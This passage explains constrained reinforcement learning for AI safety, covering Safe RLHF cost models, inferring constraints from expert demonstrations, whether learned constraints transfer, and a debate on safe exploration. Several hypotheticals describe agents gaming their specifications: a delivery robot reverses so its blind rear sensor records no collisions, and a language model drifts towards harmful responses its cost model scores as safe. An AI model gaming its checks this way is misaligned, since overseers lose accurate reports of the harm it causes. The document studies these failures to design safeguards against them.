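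An agent can also exploit a gap in the cost function that nobody knew about. Suppose the delivery robot detects collisions with a sensor on its front bumper but has none at the back. It can cross the square in reverse, which is slower and earns 9 instead of 10. It still has 0.2 collisions per trip, but records none of them. With the limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the best policy for the constrained problem crosses forwards on a quarter of trips and in reverse on the rest. This policy has a return of 9.25 and causes an average of four collisions in twenty trips, of which the robot records one.

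A penalty fails in the same way, since any weight above 5 per recorded collision makes the robot reverse on every trip. A stricter threshold makes the problem worse. At a limit of 0.05, the robot earns 2.25 more than it could by actually keeping to the limit, and at a limit of zero it earns 3 more. The operator has to fix the sensor, which means fixing the cost function.

### The reply of 2019

Many alignment researchers try to avoid hand-written specifications altogether, because these tend to leave out some unsafe behaviour or reward something harmful by accident. They derive the objective from human data instead, for example from people's choices between two examples of an agent's behaviour. Ray and colleagues answer that constraints are compatible with this approach and may improve it. Their reply makes four claims:

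1. The techniques that learn reward functions from people can also learn cost functions.
2. Safety requirements are easier to learn when they are separate from the task.
3. Learned requirements carry over from one task to another.
4. Agents meet such requirements more robustly.

They treat the first claim as straightforward and mark the other three as conjectures. For the second, they argue that a learning algorithm usually needs less data when it searches a narrower set of solutions that suits the problem, and that dividing instructions into "do" and "don't" narrows the set usefully. For the third, they argue that a reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the robot is building.

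Their experiments used hand-written costs, so they tested none of this. The algorithm comparisons described earlier are relevant to the fourth claim, and later research has tested the other three.

### Learning a cost from human labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the main early attempt to train a language model under a learned constraint. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Because each person can give only one preference per pair, they have to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, if the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer.

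Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers for separate judgements. A worker checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The worker then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The rankings and safety labels for harm trained a cost model C. For a pair in which response y is more harmful than response z, the cost model learns to minimize

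−log σ(C(y) − C(z)) − log σ(s_y C(y)) − log σ(s_z C(z)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term favours a higher cost for the more harmful response. The other two favour positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for safe ones. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and harmful, which makes a threshold easier to interpret than it is for most graded costs.

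The team then trained the language model with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds of labelling and training. According to the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful responses on a set of test prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer the final model in about 89 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

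The constraint accounts for only part of this improvement, because each round also added new labels and, from the second round, prompts that had provoked harmful responses. Two comparisons from the first round are better tests of the method itself. In the first, workers gave a single overall preference for the same responses, and training still made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less. In the second, Dai and colleagues kept the separate models but fixed the weight on the cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged these comparisons, still rated the adjusted multiplier higher.

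Workers were also more consistent when they labelled helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 percent of safety judgements, but only 61.7 percent of overall preferences. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but less than 80 percent of the overall ones. This is good evidence for the conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn separately, at least when people state their judgements directly.

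A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8 percent of test responses as safe or harmful and correctly ranked 70.4 percent of pairs. People, not the cost model, judged the final responses and found few harmful ones, so the model's errors did not ruin the result on those test prompts. But longer training against the same cost model could lead the language model towards harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, just as the delivery robot learns to reverse.

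### From an average to every response

Dai and colleagues began by requiring that every response to every prompt have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added a parameter to tighten that limit.

A limit on this average is looser than a limit on the number of harmful responses, because safe responses have negative costs that offset the costs of harmful ones. Suppose 90 percent of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and 10 percent have a cost of 8. The average is −1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. The model could even offset further harmful responses by making its safe responses more cautious. An indicator cost, which is 0 for a safe response and 1 for a harmful one, prevents this offsetting.

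Researchers have since proposed stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text.

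*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes the multiplier because its guarantees hold only on average over a training run, and averaging the parameters of a large language model is impractical. The paper's own penalty on excess cost, described earlier, limits only the expected cost, so individual responses can still be harmful.

Scoring single responses is also a poor way to measure harms that build up over a conversation. Safe RLHF handled only one prompt and one response at a time. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the interaction as a constrained Markov decision process with no fixed end, since people may keep talking to a model indefinitely. Its two algorithms learn from human preferences without first fitting a reward model, and the paper proves that they converge to the best policy.

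Learning the cost function from human feedback does not make training itself safe. In Safe RLHF, the model being trained writes harmful responses that crowdworkers then have to read, and the team held regular in-person meetings to reduce the workers' stress. Some newer methods also run slightly altered copies of the model to ask people which behaves better, and a copy can be harmful even if the original is not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, including the altered copies, to meet all the harmlessness constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. The guarantee therefore covers exploration itself, but safety still means a low expected cost according to human feedback.

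A learned cost function can be reused to train other models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost model from Safe RLHF to train Pythia-70m, a different and much smaller language model. Reuse saves a lot of labelling, but it passes on the mistakes in the original labels and cost model. *Safe RLHF-V* instead collected new data for models that handle images as well as text. Its labels distinguish minor, moderate and severe harm, so a designer could set a separate threshold for each.

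### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

People often follow rules that they would struggle to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as the task of inferring such implicit constraints from expert demonstrations.

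The basic idea is that if experts never take a rewarding shortcut, something probably forbids it. The designer supplies the reward function and recordings of experts at work. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint, which at first permits everything.
2. Compare the policy's behaviour with the experts'.
3. Change the constraint so that it penalizes what the policy does and the experts do not.

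The recordings rarely determine the constraint completely. If they show only couriers who take the long route to one address, the algorithm may forbid the square, the park and every other street. Kim and colleagues explain that constraints learned this way typically forbid everything the expert did not do. The researchers reduce this problem by using demonstrations of many tasks in the same environment. Couriers who visit forty addresses use many more streets, and the algorithm can't forbid a street that any of them uses.

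These experiments offer less support for the conjecture about easier learning. In step 1, the algorithm has to solve a constrained problem with its own multiplier, λ. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, shows that this is often unnecessary. If any multiple of an allowed cost function c is also allowed, the algorithm can learn the product λc directly, and the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, the simpler method did as well as or better than an established method with a multiplier. It also used a different learning algorithm, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that it is always better.

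Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in theory in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare learning a separate cost function with learning a correction to the reward, which assigns a number to each state and action so that the expert's behaviour is optimal. Leaving aside other constants, the bound on the number of samples is larger for the cost function by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 for γ = 0.9. Learning the cost takes more data because the algorithm must also estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's.

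Separating what an agent should do from what it should not do seems to help people who label behaviour, but it can make inference from demonstrations harder. Hugessen and colleagues keep part of the separation, because the designer still supplies the task reward and the algorithm infers only what to add to it.

### Whether a learned constraint carries over

Yue and colleagues also tested the conjecture about transfer, and here the separate cost function did better. In their main example, one path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state explains this choice by reducing the unsafe path's value to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction leaves the unsafe path worth 1, so the agent takes it. With a learned constraint that forbids the unsafe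 state, the agent takes the safe path in both environments.

This is the same failure as when the operator doubled the delivery rewards and left the collision penalty unchanged. Yue and colleagues observed it in four small grid worlds. They learned reward corrections and cost functions from an expert in environments where reaching the goal earned 1, then tested them in versions where it earned between 2 and 15 and the agent's actions were more often random. The reward corrections led to unsafe policies. The cost functions eliminated violations, and the agents earned about as much as the expert. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction between learned punishments, which rewards in a new environment may outweigh, and learned constraints, which still rule the behaviour out.

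The guarantee in Yue and colleagues' theory covers only actions that break the constraint in both environments, so it offers no protection from a danger that exists only in the new one. It also requires a threshold of zero. With a positive threshold, a transferred cost function can lead to unsafe behaviour too, although it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a correction is.

The advantage may depend more on how the designer uses the learned cost function than on how the algorithm learned it. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a cost learned by their simpler method can serve as a constraint in a new task, with a new multiplier to set its scale. A designer could therefore use the simpler method to learn the cost and still enforce it with a threshold.

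Changes in the machine cause a different problem, because the inferred constraint can depend on how the original machine moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, the inferred constraint covers every state from which failure is inevitable, not only the failures themselves. Suppose the experts' robots travel at 2 metres per second and need 2 metres to stop. No safe recording shows a robot at that speed within 2 metres of a crossing it must not enter. The recordings therefore fit a rule against being that close at that speed as well as they fit a rule against entering the crossing.

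A new robot with brakes twice as strong could stop in 1 metre, but the learned constraint would still keep it 2 metres away. A robot with brakes half as strong would need 4 metres to stop, but a filter that checks only whether the robot's current state is forbidden would let it get within 3 metres at full speed, too late to stop. Qadri and colleagues conclude that learned constraints do not simply transfer between machines that move differently. "Do not strike a human" applies to every robot, as Ray and colleagues wrote, but the rule an algorithm infers may depend on the recorded robot's brakes.

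Learned constraints can still transfer between agents. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) successfully reused them for simulated agents with different bodies and rewards. Transfer is probably easiest when the constraint concerns a place and both machines can turn away from it quickly.

Constraints written in words might carry over even more easily. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning rules in natural language from examples of good and bad behaviour, such as drinking a poisonous potion in a text game as a bad example. When they moved the danger zones in a text-based navigation task, their agent broke fewer constraints. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and a small game is only weak evidence about agents with access to real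 accounts or machines.

### Safe exploration or reward design

In 2019 and 2020, shortly after the release of Safety Gym, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated what such work contributes to safety. Shah distinguished exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. In the first, a policy may gather information it can use in the same episode, as when the delivery robot looks round a corner to see how crowded the square is before choosing a route. In the second, a training algorithm tries actions to improve later policies, as when it sends the robot through the square to learn the collision rate. Ordinary training rewards the first kind, but designers have to add the second, for example by making some actions random.

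Hubinger accepted the distinction and argued that safe exploration research is really about making exploration across episodes less harmful. He regarded a constraint as part of the objective, written slightly differently. On this view, constrained optimization is mainly a way to engineer the reward, and it is a safe-exploration technique only insofar as it limits what the agent tries across episodes.

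Shah saw two separate proposals in Safety Gym. One is to specify objectives as rewards plus constraints, because the right penalty weight is hard to find. The other is to count violations throughout training. He thought the algorithms try to improve exploration rather than suppress it, for instance by keeping an agent from forgetting a crash and hitting the wall again.

The two views are compatible, and which fits better depends on the algorithm. Hubinger's description suits a Lagrangian method that starts with a multiplier of zero, since the agent causes harm before the constraint has any effect. It suits SOOPER less well, because its threshold determines which actions the agent may try.

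Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about the term "safe exploration". Shah reported that machine-learning researchers usually take it to mean that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Hubinger found "accident" unclear, because a failure that the engineer did not intend may be what the agent's learned goal favours. Shah replied that he was describing the usual definition, not recommending it for very capable systems. He argued that the definition works for a self-driving car because an engineer outside the system can say what counts as a mistake and use that knowledge to guide training.

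Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, questioned both the division into episodes and the sharp line between accidents and other behaviour. He expected episodes to become obsolete, since people learn without them. Hubinger answered that exploration rewarded by training would still differ from exploration that is not. Ray also expected, though only weakly, a smooth range from what people want to what they do not want. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but people would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints. Such a range would be a reason to use graded costs, or a penalty for mild harms such as wear.

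Hubinger's deeper concern was that an agent may explore in ways that serve the goal it has learned, without testing whether that goal is the right one. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for the arrows. In a larger maze, exploration makes it better at finding arrows, but gives it no reason to check whether people wanted it to reach the exit. A limit on collisions would not reveal the mistake either.

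He asked whether constraints or uncertainty about the objective were the better way to control exploration. Shah replied that an agent with the right uncertainty should simply act optimally. Hubinger agreed but thought that the right uncertainty could be very hard to obtain, which left the practical question open. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI agents, still warns that agents can game badly specified constraints, and recommends treating the stated reward as uncertain and planning conservatively.

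Uncertainty and constraints can also work together, as the robot with no rear sensor shows. Suppose it is told that rear contacts may count as collisions, and it gives this a probability of one half. It then expects 0.1 collisions from each trip in reverse. If the limit applies to this expected number, the best policy is to reverse across the square on half of all trips and take the long route on the rest. If rear contacts do count, the robot has 0.1 collisions per trip, twice the limit. If the limit must instead hold under both interpretations, reversing has no advantage and the robot returns to crossing forwards on a quarter of trips, but this precaution works only because somebody thought of rear contacts.
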